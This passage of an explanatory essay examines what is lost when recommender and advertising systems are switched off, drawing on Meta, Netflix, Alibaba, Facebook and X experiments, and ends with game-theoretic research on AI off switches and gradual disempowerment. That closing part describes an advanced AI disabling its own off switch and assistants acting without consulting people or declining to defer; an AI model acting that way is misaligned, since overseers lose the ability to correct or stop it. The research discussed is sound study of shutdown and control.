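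Underneat can still pause its campaigns at any time and controls how much it spends, but it has handed over most of the decisions about how to spend the money. Li said that advertisers who use several of the tools see their gains compound, so those who gain the most from Advantage+ will also have the most work to do if they leave.

### Creators, publishers and sellers

Unlike advertisers, creators have no campaign to pause. Li says that over half of the recommended posts in Instagram's Feed are now less than a day old, more than double the share a year earlier. This helps creators with few followers find an audience quickly. But if Instagram fell back to a chronological feed of followed accounts, those creators would reach almost no one except their existing followers, while a celebrity would lose much less of their audience.

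A news publisher may depend on a platform for readers and on an advertising engine to sell the space beside its articles. If one company runs both, the publisher could lose readers and revenue on the same day. A supplier whose heaters sell well because a shop recommends them may make longer-lasting commitments, such as hiring staff and ordering parts, expecting the recommendations to continue. The shop can test its own fallbacks but doesn't know whether its suppliers have any.

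### Targets and budgets

A successful system also changes what managers regard as normal. Suppose the shop sold £10 million of goods a year before it had a recommender, and the recommender adds 5 per cent. The next budget starts from £10.5 million, and the shop hires staff and signs leases that it could not have afforded before. Two years later, managers see switching off the recommender as a £500,000 cut in annual sales. Sales would only return to a level that was once satisfactory, but the shop now needs the higher sales to pay its wages and rent.

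New products can depend on the system from the day they launch. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that the company planned to build more apps and use its recommendation systems to promote them to people likely to be interested, as it had done with Threads, a social network that now has 500 million monthly users. Managers of a new app would then count on recommenders on Meta's other apps to help them meet their growth targets.

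Meta's budget depends almost entirely on advertising. According to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026), advertisements brought in $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Capital spending that quarter was $34.91 billion, and Meta expected a total of at least $135 billion for the year. In *Meta's advertising engine keeps pace with its AI build-out*, Hsiao (2026) describes the advertising business as growing fast enough to support one of the largest infrastructure programmes in the technology industry.

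This spending leaves less room for a loss of advertising revenue. Meta (2026) reported that quarterly costs had risen 68 per cent in a year and revenue 26 per cent, so operating income fell from 40 per cent of revenue to 20 per cent. If costs had stayed fixed, it would have taken a 40 per cent drop in revenue to wipe out operating income in the 2025 quarter, but only a 20 per cent drop in 2026. This comparison is rough, because Meta could cut some costs and part of the increase came from legal charges that may not recur. The company also had $90.3 billion in cash and marketable securities in mid-2026, so it could survive a bad quarter. But its managers would find it harder than a year earlier to approve a safety measure that cost a tenth of revenue, even though the advertising engine itself was no harder to stop.

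They would also have to explain the loss to investors. In its results for the third quarter of 2025, Meta (2025) warned that the European Commission might demand further changes to its less personalised advertisements, and that these could significantly reduce European revenue as early as the following quarter. If Meta personalised advertisements less without a regulator's order, it would presumably have to issue a similar warning and defend the decision as its own.

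### Authority that an organisation can't afford to use

As an organisation comes to depend on the system, its managers keep the legal right and the technical access to stop it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that this may not be enough. Their paper analyses how AI in general could contribute to catastrophes, and why an off-switch might fail to prevent one. They argue that an organisation with no workable alternative to a system may find it increasingly difficult to intervene, even though its formal authority stays the same. For them, the important question is whether the organisation could reverse the delegation in practice.

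Competition may explain why organisations let themselves become dependent on these systems. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists dependence on AI systems among the possible results of a race between companies to automate. Suppose one shop employs people who could run the business without its recommender, and a rival dismisses the equivalent staff and cuts its prices. The first shop may have to do the same or lose its customers, even if both would rather have kept the ability to switch their recommenders off.

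*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people's work and cooperation. The paper argues that if AI gradually replaces these, people could lose their influence without any AI system seizing power, through a long series of steps that each looked reasonable at the time.

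These arguments mostly concern AI that does far more than rank posts, and none of the three works measures dependence on a recommender. Sienicki and Sienicki list factors that affect an organisation's capacity to intervene, including its dependence on the system and the availability of independent fallbacks, but they don't quantify them. A shop that can't manage without its recommender is also a much less serious problem than a society that has lost control of its future. But the claim about authority applies to the shop without modification, because it requires only that stopping would cause greater losses than the managers are willing to accept.

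Sienicki and Sienicki think this outcome is avoidable, because independent fallbacks, staff who keep their expertise and tested changeover procedures can all make a shutdown less disruptive. They caution that safeguards which appear separate may fail together if they rely on the same source of information, as the shop's five fallbacks do. The shop could address this by having its analyst prepare all five sets of figures every week without the recommender, and by rehearsing a shutdown with every team at once.

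If the extra work costs £300 a week, the shop spends £15,600 a year to avoid losing £30,000 in a shutdown. The work pays for itself only if the shop stops the recommender at least once every two years or so. A shop that expects to stop it less often would save money by dropping the work, but the next manager who wanted to stop the recommender would again face the full £30,000 loss.

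## What is lost when the system is switched off?

When a company turns off a recommender, the company loses something, and so do its users and third parties such as sellers, creators and news sites. These losses are separate from any harm that people avoid as a result. Arguments about switching off often add the three losses together, or treat the company's loss as a measure of the other two.

Suppose a shopping site recommends a lamp from a small workshop, and a customer buys it for £20. The lamp is worth £26 to her, so she is £6 better off. The workshop spends £14 on making and delivering it and pays the site £1 in commission, leaving a £5 profit. If the site turns its recommender off and the customer buys nothing, she loses £6, the workshop £5 and the site £1. But she might instead find a similar lamp from a big brand at the same price, worth £24 to her. She then loses only £2 and the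 site loses nothing, while the workshop still loses £5 and the brand gains about as much. The workshop's sales fall by £20 in both cases, but the total loss is £12 in the first and about £2 in the second, so the fall in sales is a poor measure of the total loss.

### What the company loses depends on the fallback

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated how much less people would watch if Netflix replaced its recommender with something simpler. Netflix did not actually make the replacement. The researchers built a statistical model of what two million American users chose from about 7,000 titles. In the model, users' viewing histories reveal their tastes, and a title becomes more attractive if Netflix recommends it. The researchers worked out how much more attractive from ordinary variation in what the recommender showed to similar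 users. They then simulated three replacements:

| Replacement | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The same popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation, an older personalised method | −4% | +37.5% |

Engagement here means the chance that a user watches anything on a given day. Concentration is the sum of every title's squared share of viewing, so it rises when a few hits take more of the audience. Matrix factorisation, which Netflix relied on about ten years ago, predicts what someone will like from patterns in many users' choices.

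Netflix tested the model in a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users, showing each group more titles of one kind, such as films or unscripted series. The predicted shifts in viewing had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts. This is good evidence that the model can predict the effects of small changes to the recommendations, but replacing the whole recommender would be a much bigger change. Five of the six authors worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it.

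The share of activity that passes through a recommender is a poor guide to what a company would lose without it. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports that recommendations lead to about 80 per cent of the hours people spend watching Netflix. In the simulation, however, even random suggestions reduced engagement by only 16 per cent. The first figure counts hours and the second counts days with any viewing, so they measure different things. But people who would have picked a recommended film can also search for one, accept a different suggestion or carry on with a series they have already started.

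The size of the loss depends heavily on what replaces the system. Netflix would lose 12 per cent of engagement if it showed everyone the same popular titles, but only 4 per cent if it went back to a plain version of its old method. It could therefore avoid two-thirds of the larger loss by keeping an older model in working order.

Zielnicki and colleagues think their estimates are probably too low. Users pay attention to Netflix's suggestions partly because past ones were good, and the simulation assumes they would trust the replacement just as much. After a few weeks of poor suggestions, users might stop looking at them. The daily loss could then be larger in a long shutdown than in a short one.

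Even without switching a recommender off, a service can lose viewing if it stops improving it. Aridor and colleagues analysed an experiment on 8.56 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it stood at the start. The other received every improvement Netflix released, and it watched more and relied more on recommendations. This randomised experiment on the live service is stronger evidence than the simulation, though it tested a much milder intervention.

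A company that employs editors could also fall back on them. *The Editor and the Algorithm* describes an experiment in which an algorithm took over one slot on a news site's home page and drew about 4 per cent more clicks than human editors did. The algorithm did worse than the editors for readers about whom it had little data, but better for regular readers. Readers at the 65th percentile of visits (50 visits) clicked 18.5 per cent more on its choices than on the editors'. If the site handed the slot back to its editors, it would lose few clicks overall and might serve its newest readers better.

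The largest losses occurred in an experiment on 555,800 customers of Alibaba, the Chinese shopping company. In *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), Tianshu Sun and colleagues describe stopping the home page recommender from using personal data for a random group of these customers. The recommender kept running, but chose products without data on who the customer was or what they had bought before. According to a summary by USC Marshall (2023), the business school where Sun was a professor, clicks on recommended products were 75 per cent lower and the value of purchases 81 per cent lower.

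The summary does not make clear whether the 81 per cent covers everything these customers bought or only what they bought through the home page. If it covers only home-page purchases, some customers may have searched for the same products and bought them anyway, and Alibaba's real loss would be smaller. The 75 per cent fall is in clicks on recommended products only, whereas the Netflix estimates cover all viewing. Even so, a shopping site probably depends more on personal data than Netflix does, because it has far more products and its customers haven't already paid for them.

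### A worse feed that earned more

A company can also make money by switching off a recommender, at least for a while. In February 2018 a Facebook researcher almost entirely turned off the News Feed's ranking for 0.05 per cent of users. *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021) revealed the test, drawing on leaked documents.

According to a report quoted in Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021), users whose News Feed algorithm was turned off engaged with posts much less and hid 50 per cent more posts. They also saw twice as many posts from public pages they didn't follow, often because a friend had commented there. Facebook normally shows far fewer of these posts because users keep complaining about them. But people also scrolled for longer in search of something interesting, so they saw more advertisements and brought in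 more revenue.

Techdirt notes that frustrated users might eventually have left and taken the extra revenue with them. The evidence is also an internal summary that outsiders can't easily check. If the summary is accurate, switching off ranking hurt users but earned Facebook more money. The company was still selling advertisements between the unranked posts, so it profited from the time people wasted.

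### Chronological feeds in the 2020 election

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on chronological feeds, which Meta and outside academics collaborated on during the 2020 US presidential election. Meta recruited American adults through invitations at the top of their Facebook and Instagram feeds. From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first while the others kept the usual ranking, and the researchers surveyed both groups about their political views.

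People with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on both platforms and engaged less with what they saw. They spent some of the freed time on competitors. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that time on TikTok rose by 36 per cent, or about 2.2 hours over the whole study, and time on YouTube by 20 per cent, or about 5.6 hours.

The content changed as well. On Facebook, the share of posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 48.1 per cent and the share from opposing sources fell from 20.7 to 18.7 per cent, so more came from sources in between. Uncivil posts fell by almost half, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Users' political polarisation and political knowledge did not change significantly.

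A companion experiment tested a narrower change, in which Meta kept the ranking but removed reshared posts. Participants without reshares spent about 5 per cent less time on Facebook each day than those with ordinary feeds (64 per cent more than the average American user, compared with 73 per cent more). (Iyer appears to have mistaken the 73 per cent figure for the fall in time among people with chronological feeds.) Those without reshares saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. Within the sample, they also knew less about the news, so even this change had a drawback for users.

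In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter to *Science*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) disputed the finding about untrustworthy sources. They pointed out that Meta had made 63 break-glass changes to Facebook's ranking during the experiment, to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. For part of the experiment, Guess and colleagues had therefore compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that was suppressing untrustworthy news more than usual. Using a different set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources had fallen by around 24 per cent.

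A rough calculation suggests that the emergency changes could account for part of the ranked feed's advantage. Guess and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share was 40.9 per cent lower in the ranked feed, or about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. The experiment lasted 91 days, 51 of them from election day onwards. If the emergency changes cut such posts by 24 per cent on those 51 days, the ranked feed would have contained about 68 without them, still 32 per cent fewer than the chronological feed. The calculation is inconclusive because Guess and colleagues judged a source by whether users had repeatedly reported it, while Bagchi and colleagues relied on ratings of news websites.

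*Science* published the letter alongside a reply from Guess and colleagues, Courthouse News reported. They had acknowledged in their original paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced its changes publicly at the time, but that the researchers hadn't discussed them much.

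Switching off a ranking system also removes any protections built into it. Facebook's emergency protections were part of its ranking, so turning the ranking off in December 2020 would have turned them off too.

### Does a high cost show that the system is useful?

People who defend recommenders can reasonably argue that if customers buy less and viewers watch less when a company switches its recommender off, the recommender was presumably helping them find things they wanted. The Alibaba experiment supports this view better than the feed experiments do, because spending money on a product is a stronger sign of wanting it than pausing over a post.

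The Netflix study also suggests that the recommender does not work mainly by getting people to watch whatever it displays. Zielnicki and colleagues compared the chance that someone watches a title Netflix has recommended to them with the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation. Recommending a title to an average user roughly tripled the chance of watching it, but this accounted for only 6.8 per cent of the difference. Another 51.3 per cent arose because Netflix recommends titles to people who are likely to watch them anyway, and the remaining 41.9 per cent because those people also respond more strongly than average to a recommendation.

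But a strong response to a recommendation doesn't necessarily mean that it helped. Viewers may be grateful for the suggestion or may just find it hard to resist. Zielnicki and colleagues say that people who keep their subscriptions for longer are probably better off, but they decline to say precisely how much users benefit.

Users may also lose much less than the company. Someone who spends an hour less on Instagram and an hour more on YouTube loses only the difference in value between the two, whereas Instagram loses the whole hour. In an experiment reported by Northwestern University (2026), researchers built feeds for 2,000 politically affiliated American users of Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders create feeds. Over eight weeks, people with chronological feeds had a positive experience and saw less contentious content. The same was true of people whose feeds used an algorithm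 designed to limit extreme posts by diversifying the selection, so these benefits didn't require giving up ranking.

A high switching cost may also reflect a poor fallback. Replacing Netflix's recommender with a list of popular titles costs three times as much as replacing it with matrix factorisation, although the recommender is equally useful in both cases. Similarly, the imaginary shop's cost rose from £2,000 to £30,000 as more teams connected, although its recommender did not improve.

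The argument from usefulness is therefore strongest when the company has a good fallback and still loses a lot. Even then, it covers only benefits, and a recommender can help people find films or products while also doing serious harm. But a large loss gives managers a good reason to try a narrower intervention first.

### Sellers, film-makers and news sites

Third parties may lose even when neither the company nor its users lose much. At Alibaba, removing personal data had little effect on large, well-known merchants but hurt small ones and sellers of unusual products. Without personal data, the recommender concentrated on fewer products. Purchases fell most among new customers, women, and people from smaller cities and towns.

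Aridor and colleagues use a simple model to explain why a recommender with too little information favours popular items. In the model, the recommender tries to identify the title each viewer would like best, and recommends the biggest hit when it can't. In a hypothetical audience of 100, 50 viewers would most enjoy the hit, 35 a moderately popular film and 15 an obscure one. If the recommender correctly identifies 60 per cent of the second group and 20 per cent of the third, it recommends the moderately popular film to 21 people, the obscure one to 3, and the hit to the other 76. When a list of popular titles replaces the recommender, all 100 see the hit. The moderately popular film loses 21 recommendations, while the obscure one loses only 3 because it was rarely recommended before.

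The experiment fits this explanation. As Netflix improved its recommender, viewing moved from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, and obscure ones hardly benefited. A fallback based on popularity would presumably hurt the makers of moderately popular titles most. If the fallback lasted, studios might become less willing to finance such titles.

News sites can lose readers even when Facebook only adjusts its ranking. In *Algorithms and Online News*, Chiou and Tucker (2025) studied Facebook's demotion of "engagement bait", posts that beg for likes or shares. Recently established news sites received fewer visitors from Facebook, relative to Twitter, although the more internet-savvy ones seem to have recovered sooner. Facebook users also logged off less often relative to Twitter users, so the change may have made the feed more appealing to them. When Facebook later promoted posts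 from friends, Chiou and Tucker found no evidence of an effect on visits to news sites. A platform would struggle to use these results to predict which outside businesses a full switch-off would damage, or for how long.

### Advertising without personal data

When an advertising engine is switched off, it may lose only the predictions that rely on personal data, or it may lose all its predictions. For example, a shoe company bids $1.50 per click and a car company bids $2.00 in an auction where the winner pays its own bid. Half the users are runners, who click on the shoe advertisement 3 per cent of the time. The other half click on it 0.2 per cent of the time. Both groups click on the car advertisement 1 per cent of the time.

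| What the engine knows | Runners see | Others see | Revenue per 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each user's likely response | Shoes | Cars | $32.50 |
| Average click rates | Shoes | Shoes | $24.00 |
| Bids only | Cars | Cars | $20.00 |

Without personal data, the engine can use only the overall click rate for each advertisement. At 1.6 per cent, the shoe advertisement is worth $24 per thousand impressions, against $20 for the car advertisement, so everyone sees the shoe advertisement. The platform loses 26 per cent of its revenue, and half its users see an advertisement that hardly interests them. The shoe company gets one more click per thousand impressions than before, while the car company gets none. If the engine loses its predictions too, it can only choose the higher bid. Everyone then sees the car advertisement, and the platform's loss rises to 38 per cent.

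In 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, which moved advertising on iPhones some way from the first row towards the second. A platform loses less from such a change if it can learn more from activity in its own app. A shop still knows what customers buy through its app, whereas the maker of a small game may know almost nothing about its players.

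One platform's loss can also be larger than the loss to advertising as a whole. If only one platform stops using personal data, the car company can move its budget to a rival that still does, but it has less reason to move if every platform stops at the same time. Meta warned investors that less personalised advertisements could reduce its European revenue, but some of that money might have gone to its competitors.

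### What remains after the switch-off

Turning a recommender off stops future recommendations, but users keep the habits and connections they formed while it was on. The clearest evidence comes from X, where users in 2023 could choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Some people therefore switched the ranking on, some switched it off, and others kept the feed they had. The table shows the effect of each switch in percentage points, compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed there.

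| Outcome | Switching the ranking on | Switching the ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Thought the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching the ranked feed on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off is. A shortage of participants doesn't explain the difference, because about three times as many people started on the ranked feed as on the chronological one. Neither switch significantly affected people's well-being or their hostility towards the other party.

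Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow help explain the asymmetry. The ranked feed contained 27 per cent more posts by political activists and 58 per cent fewer by news organisations than the chronological one. People who switched the ranked feed on started following conservative activists, while those who switched it off kept following the same accounts as before and so still saw those accounts' posts in chronological order.

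The researchers also looked at what a smaller group's chronological feeds contained. Among people who had originally used the chronological feed and never switched, about 15 in every hundred posts in those feeds came from conservative accounts. For those who spent the seven weeks on the ranked feed, the figure was 24, or 60 per cent more. A chronological feed can therefore still reflect the ranked feed's influence, just as a bestseller list still contains the heaters that a shop's recommender used to promote.

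Another possible explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed react differently to what they see. Most users started on the ranked feed because it was the default, while those on the chronological feed had chosen it. Gauthier and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for age, education and other known differences, but they couldn't adjust for personality. The study also covered only one platform during one summer.

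If Gauthier and colleagues are right about the followed accounts, the 2020 experiment is weaker evidence that Facebook's ranking had no effect on political attitudes. Participants had used the ranked feed for years before the researchers switched it off, and any effect on their opinions or on the accounts they followed could have outlasted the three-month study. Gauthier and colleagues note that political polarisation did fall in an earlier experiment, in 2018, in which people stopped using Facebook entirely and so no longer saw posts from the accounts they followed, ranked or not.

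Friend suggestions can have even longer-lasting effects, because each new connection creates opportunities for others. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations*, simulated a growing social network. Each newcomer connects with some strangers and then with some of those strangers' friends. During part of the simulation, a recommender also suggests friends of friends to everyone. The researchers ran the same network with and without the recommender and measured its effect at any moment as the difference between the two runs.

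Suppose the recommender introduces Ann to Bob, and the platform then turns it off. Cara later joins, meets Ann, and meets Bob through her. The recommender never suggested that Cara and Bob connect, but they would probably not have met if it had not introduced Ann to Bob. In the simulation, indirect effects like this kept the network different long after the recommendations stopped. When the researchers removed these effects, the network moved back more quickly towards the shape it would have had without a recommender.

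In the simulation, suggesting friends of friends at first made the number of connections per person more equal but eventually made it less equal, and inequality sometimes increased more after the recommendations had ended. An operator who checked the network on the day of the switch-off could conclude that the recommender had reduced inequality. The simulation used two very simple recommenders on an artificial network, so it can show that such delays are possible but not how long they would last on Facebook or LinkedIn.

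To undo these effects, a platform would have to delete connections as well as stop suggesting them. X could in principle remove from each user's follow list every account the user followed after seeing it in the ranked feed. But users may now value some of those accounts, and many would see following them as their own choice.

Creators also adapt to a recommender, and an experiment on a small share of users can't measure what would happen if creators had to adapt to its absence. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this point about the 2020 experiment. Almost everyone on Facebook still had a ranked feed, so people had the same reasons as before to write posts that would rank well, and participants with chronological feeds saw those posts too. If Facebook switched ranking off for everyone, writers who had learned to provoke replies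 would gain less from doing so, but anyone who posted every hour would appear near the top of their followers' feeds more often.

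## When would a rational overseer press the switch?

A manager deciding whether to switch off a recommender has to weigh these losses against a harm whose size may be uncertain. The best-known formal model of such a decision is the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced in *The Off-Switch Game*. They were worried that an advanced AI might disable its own off switch, because it can't achieve its objective once it is off. Today's recommenders don't do this, but the model also specifies when a person should press the switch, and that part applies to any system that has one.

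### The off-switch game

The game has two players, a human and a robot, and the robot moves first. It can act without consulting the human, announce the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or presses the switch. Both players want what is best for the human. The action is worth U to her, and switching off is worth 0. She knows U, but the robot knows only how probable each value of U is.

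| Robot's move | Human presses the switch | Human doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0 | U |
| Acts at once | U | U |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.7, −6 with probability 0.2 and −40 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 7 − 1.2 − 4 = 1.8 on average. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action when it is worth +10 and presses the switch otherwise, so waiting is worth 7 on average. That is 5.2 more than acting at once, the next best option.

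Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version of this in their Theorem 1. If the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Compared with acting at once, waiting avoids the bad outcomes, which is worth 5.2 here. Compared with switching off, it keeps the good outcomes, which is worth 7. The robot's incentive to wait, written Δ, is the smaller of these two gains:

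Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}

Here E is an average and P is a probability. Neither gain can be negative, and both are greater than zero if U could be positive or negative. The proof relies on the human pressing the switch only when the action is bad for her. If the robot expected lightning to stop it at random, it would have no reason to wait and see whether it struck.

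The result weakens when the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. In their model of human error, the person is more likely to choose wrongly when little is at stake, and β measures how error-prone she is. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) derive a rule for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The robot waits only if μ is between −σ²/(2β) and +σ²/(2β).

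If σ is 10 and β is 5, for example, the robot waits as long as it expects the action to be worth between −10 and 10. The human would wrongly allow an action worth −10 about 12 per cent of the time. If β rises to 10, she would allow it about 27 per cent of the time, and the robot stops consulting her once it expects a value above 5. A designer could make the robot wait more often by making it less certain about U, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies is also less useful.

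### Adding a cost of switching off

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the value of switching off at 0 "without loss of generality". The theorem still holds for other values, because one can subtract the value of being off from every payoff. Later versions of the game include that value explicitly. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives being off its own payoff, which can vary with the circumstances. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), switching off restores the status quo. In that paper's example, a robot proposes a new risotto recipe, and the status quo is the best recipe the cook already knows. The cook can go back to that recipe on any evening, but a shop whose staff have forgotten how to choose products has no comparable status quo to restore.

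*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists three requirements for solving the shutdown problem. People must be able to turn the system off safely, the system must neither block nor force its own shutdown, and it must pursue its objectives effectively the rest of the time. An ordinary recommender easily meets the last two, but turning it off safely is harder if that also stops other teams' work.

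The following extension does not come from any of these papers. It adds a switching cost, c, so that being off is worth −c instead of 0, and U is the value of letting the system continue. The viewing or sales that the system would have gone on producing already count towards U, so c covers only the extra costs of stopping, such as refunds and unsold stock. A rational overseer presses the switch only if U is below −c, and gains −c − U by doing so. Compared with letting the system run regardless, having the switch is worth, on average:

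E[max(−c − U, 0)]

With the same three values of U as before, the results are:

| Switching cost, c | Overseer presses when U is | Chance of pressing | Value of having the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 or −40 | 30% | 5.2 |
| 2 | −6 or −40 | 30% | 4.6 |
| 10 | −40 | 10% | 3.0 |
| 30 | −40 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 50 | Never | 0% | 0 |

At c = 10, for example, the overseer gains 30 in the one case in ten when she presses the switch, so the switch is worth 3.0. At c = 50, the switch still works, but even the worst outcome isn't bad enough to justify pressing it.

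If one unit is £1,000, the costs of 2 and 30 are those of the imaginary shop, where stopping the recommender cost £2,000 when one team used it and £30,000 when five did. With these values of U, the four extra teams reduce the value of the shop's switch from £4,600 to £1,000, even though the switch itself is unchanged.

If stopping the system would cause a loss of 10 and running it would do a harm of 6, the overseer is right to leave it running. If anyone made a mistake, it was probably earlier, when the organisation let the loss from stopping grow. But this reasoning can go wrong if she repeats it every week. Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022) points out that the original game lasts only one round, and examines how far its result depends on this. Suppose each week of running does a harm of 6, and stopping causes a single loss of 10. An overseer who looks only one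 week ahead never presses the switch, and after ten weeks the total harm is 60. An overseer who looked two weeks ahead would have compared 12 with 10 and pressed it at the start.

### When one person pays and another is harmed

The overseer has so far borne both the harm and the cost of stopping. At a company, the manager who stops a recommender has to answer for the lost revenue, while much of the harm may fall on people outside. Suppose the company gains 10 from running the system in every case, and the values of U differ only because outsiders suffer different amounts of harm:

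| Probability | Gain to the company | Harm to outsiders | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 | 0 | +10 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 16 | −6 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 50 | −40 |

A manager who ignores outsiders never presses the switch, even if stopping costs nothing, because the company always gains from continuing. More realistically, fines, bad publicity and conscience might make the manager count a share k of the harm. The manager then presses only if:

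harm > (10 + c) / k

With c at 10, a manager who counts all the harm stops the system once the harm exceeds 20. One who counts half of it waits until it exceeds 40, and one who counts a quarter waits until it exceeds 80. The corresponding thresholds in U are −10, −30 and −70. The manager who counts a quarter would let even the worst case continue. Reducing c to 0 would lower that manager's threshold from 80 to 40, so lowering c can partly make up for weak concern about outsiders.

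Vetoes can also move the threshold. Suppose the company does bear the full harm, and five departments must all agree to stop. Each department receives a fifth of U, and the total switching cost is still 10. If each pays 2, they all agree to stop when U is below −10, just as a single overseer would. But if one department pays 9 and the others pay 0.25 each, that department agrees only when U/5 is below −9, so U must be below −45. It therefore vetoes a shutdown even in the worst case, when stopping would leave the company 30 better off. The company could avoid this by splitting the cost evenly, without changing the software.

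Even if their costs are equal, departments may disagree about how serious the harm is. If each has an independent 80 per cent chance of recognising the worst case, all five recognise it only 33 per cent of the time, and the value of the switch falls from 3.0 to about 1.0.

Agrawal and colleagues find that robots that would each wait for a human when alone may not all wait when they act together. In the two-robot games they analyse, this can't happen if the combined effect of the robots' actions is the sum of their separate effects, but it can if the actions interact. A platform's recommender and advertising engine do interact, since the number of advertisements people see depends on how long the feed keeps them scrolling. But neither system chooses strategically whether to wait, so the result is only a warning against judging each off switch separately.

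### Overseers who make mistakes or see too little

An overseer who often presses at the wrong time may be worse than no overseer. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) allow for any beliefs about U and any rate of human error, and show that the robot's best move depends on just five numbers: the chance that U is positive, the average of U when it is positive, the average when it is negative, and the chance that the human decides correctly in each case.

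Suppose the overseer in the main example is equally likely to be right whatever the value of U. For the switch to be better than letting the system run, she has to be right more than 57 per cent of the time with no switching cost, and more than 83 per cent of the time with a switching cost of 10. The threshold rises because every mistaken shutdown incurs the switching cost as well as losing the benefit of the system. Kennedy and colleagues cited research in which human overseers acted correctly only about half the time. If that figure applied here, the company would do better without the switch in both cases.

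These percentages may be too high. Benavoli and colleagues object that Wängberg and colleagues treat an irrational human as someone who tries to achieve the worst outcome, which is an odd way to describe a mistake. They assume instead that people struggle to tell similar options apart. Most of such an overseer's mistakes would do little harm, so she could be useful with a lower overall success rate.

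Even an overseer who reasons perfectly may lack information. Garber and colleagues give the example of a computer user who asks an AI assistant to delete some files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant doesn't, but it knows whether the code it has obtained is written for 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and refusing to run the code is worth 0.

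| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The best plan for both therefore has the assistant sometimes act without asking, even though the user is perfectly rational. In a variant of the example, giving the user more information means that the best plan has the assistant ask less often. But if she knows everything the assistant knows, it can always ask without any loss.

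A recommender's managers also see only part of what matters. If the managers in the main example had no information about which case they were in, they would know only that U averages 1.8 and would never press the switch. Suppose instead that an alarm sounds whenever U is negative but doesn't show how negative it is. U averages about −17 in those cases, so at a switching cost of 10 the managers would press the switch whenever the alarm sounded. At a switching cost of 20 they would always ignore the alarm, even though U is −40 in one of every three cases where it sounds. Better measurement of the harm would make the switch useful again at the same switching cost.

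### Why deference is not guaranteed

A robot may also have reason to distrust what the human tells it. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average and asking first is worth 40.5, so Rob asks. But if there is more than about a 1.2 per cent chance that Alice's answer doesn't reflect what she wants, Rob does better to book without asking.

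Neth argues that deferring to Alice can do harm because Rob must do as she says, as well as find out what she thinks. Listening would do no harm if Rob could still make its own decision, but with a 2 per cent chance of a misleading answer, Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. Similarly, a company's managers may welcome an internal safety review as long as bad findings don't oblige them to stop the system.

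Neth adds that some robots might not value information at all, for example if they give extra weight to the worst outcomes and guard against misleading evidence. He sees a dilemma for anyone trying to prove that an AI will always defer. The strong assumptions that make a proof possible may not hold for real systems, and weaker assumptions that hold more widely prove little.

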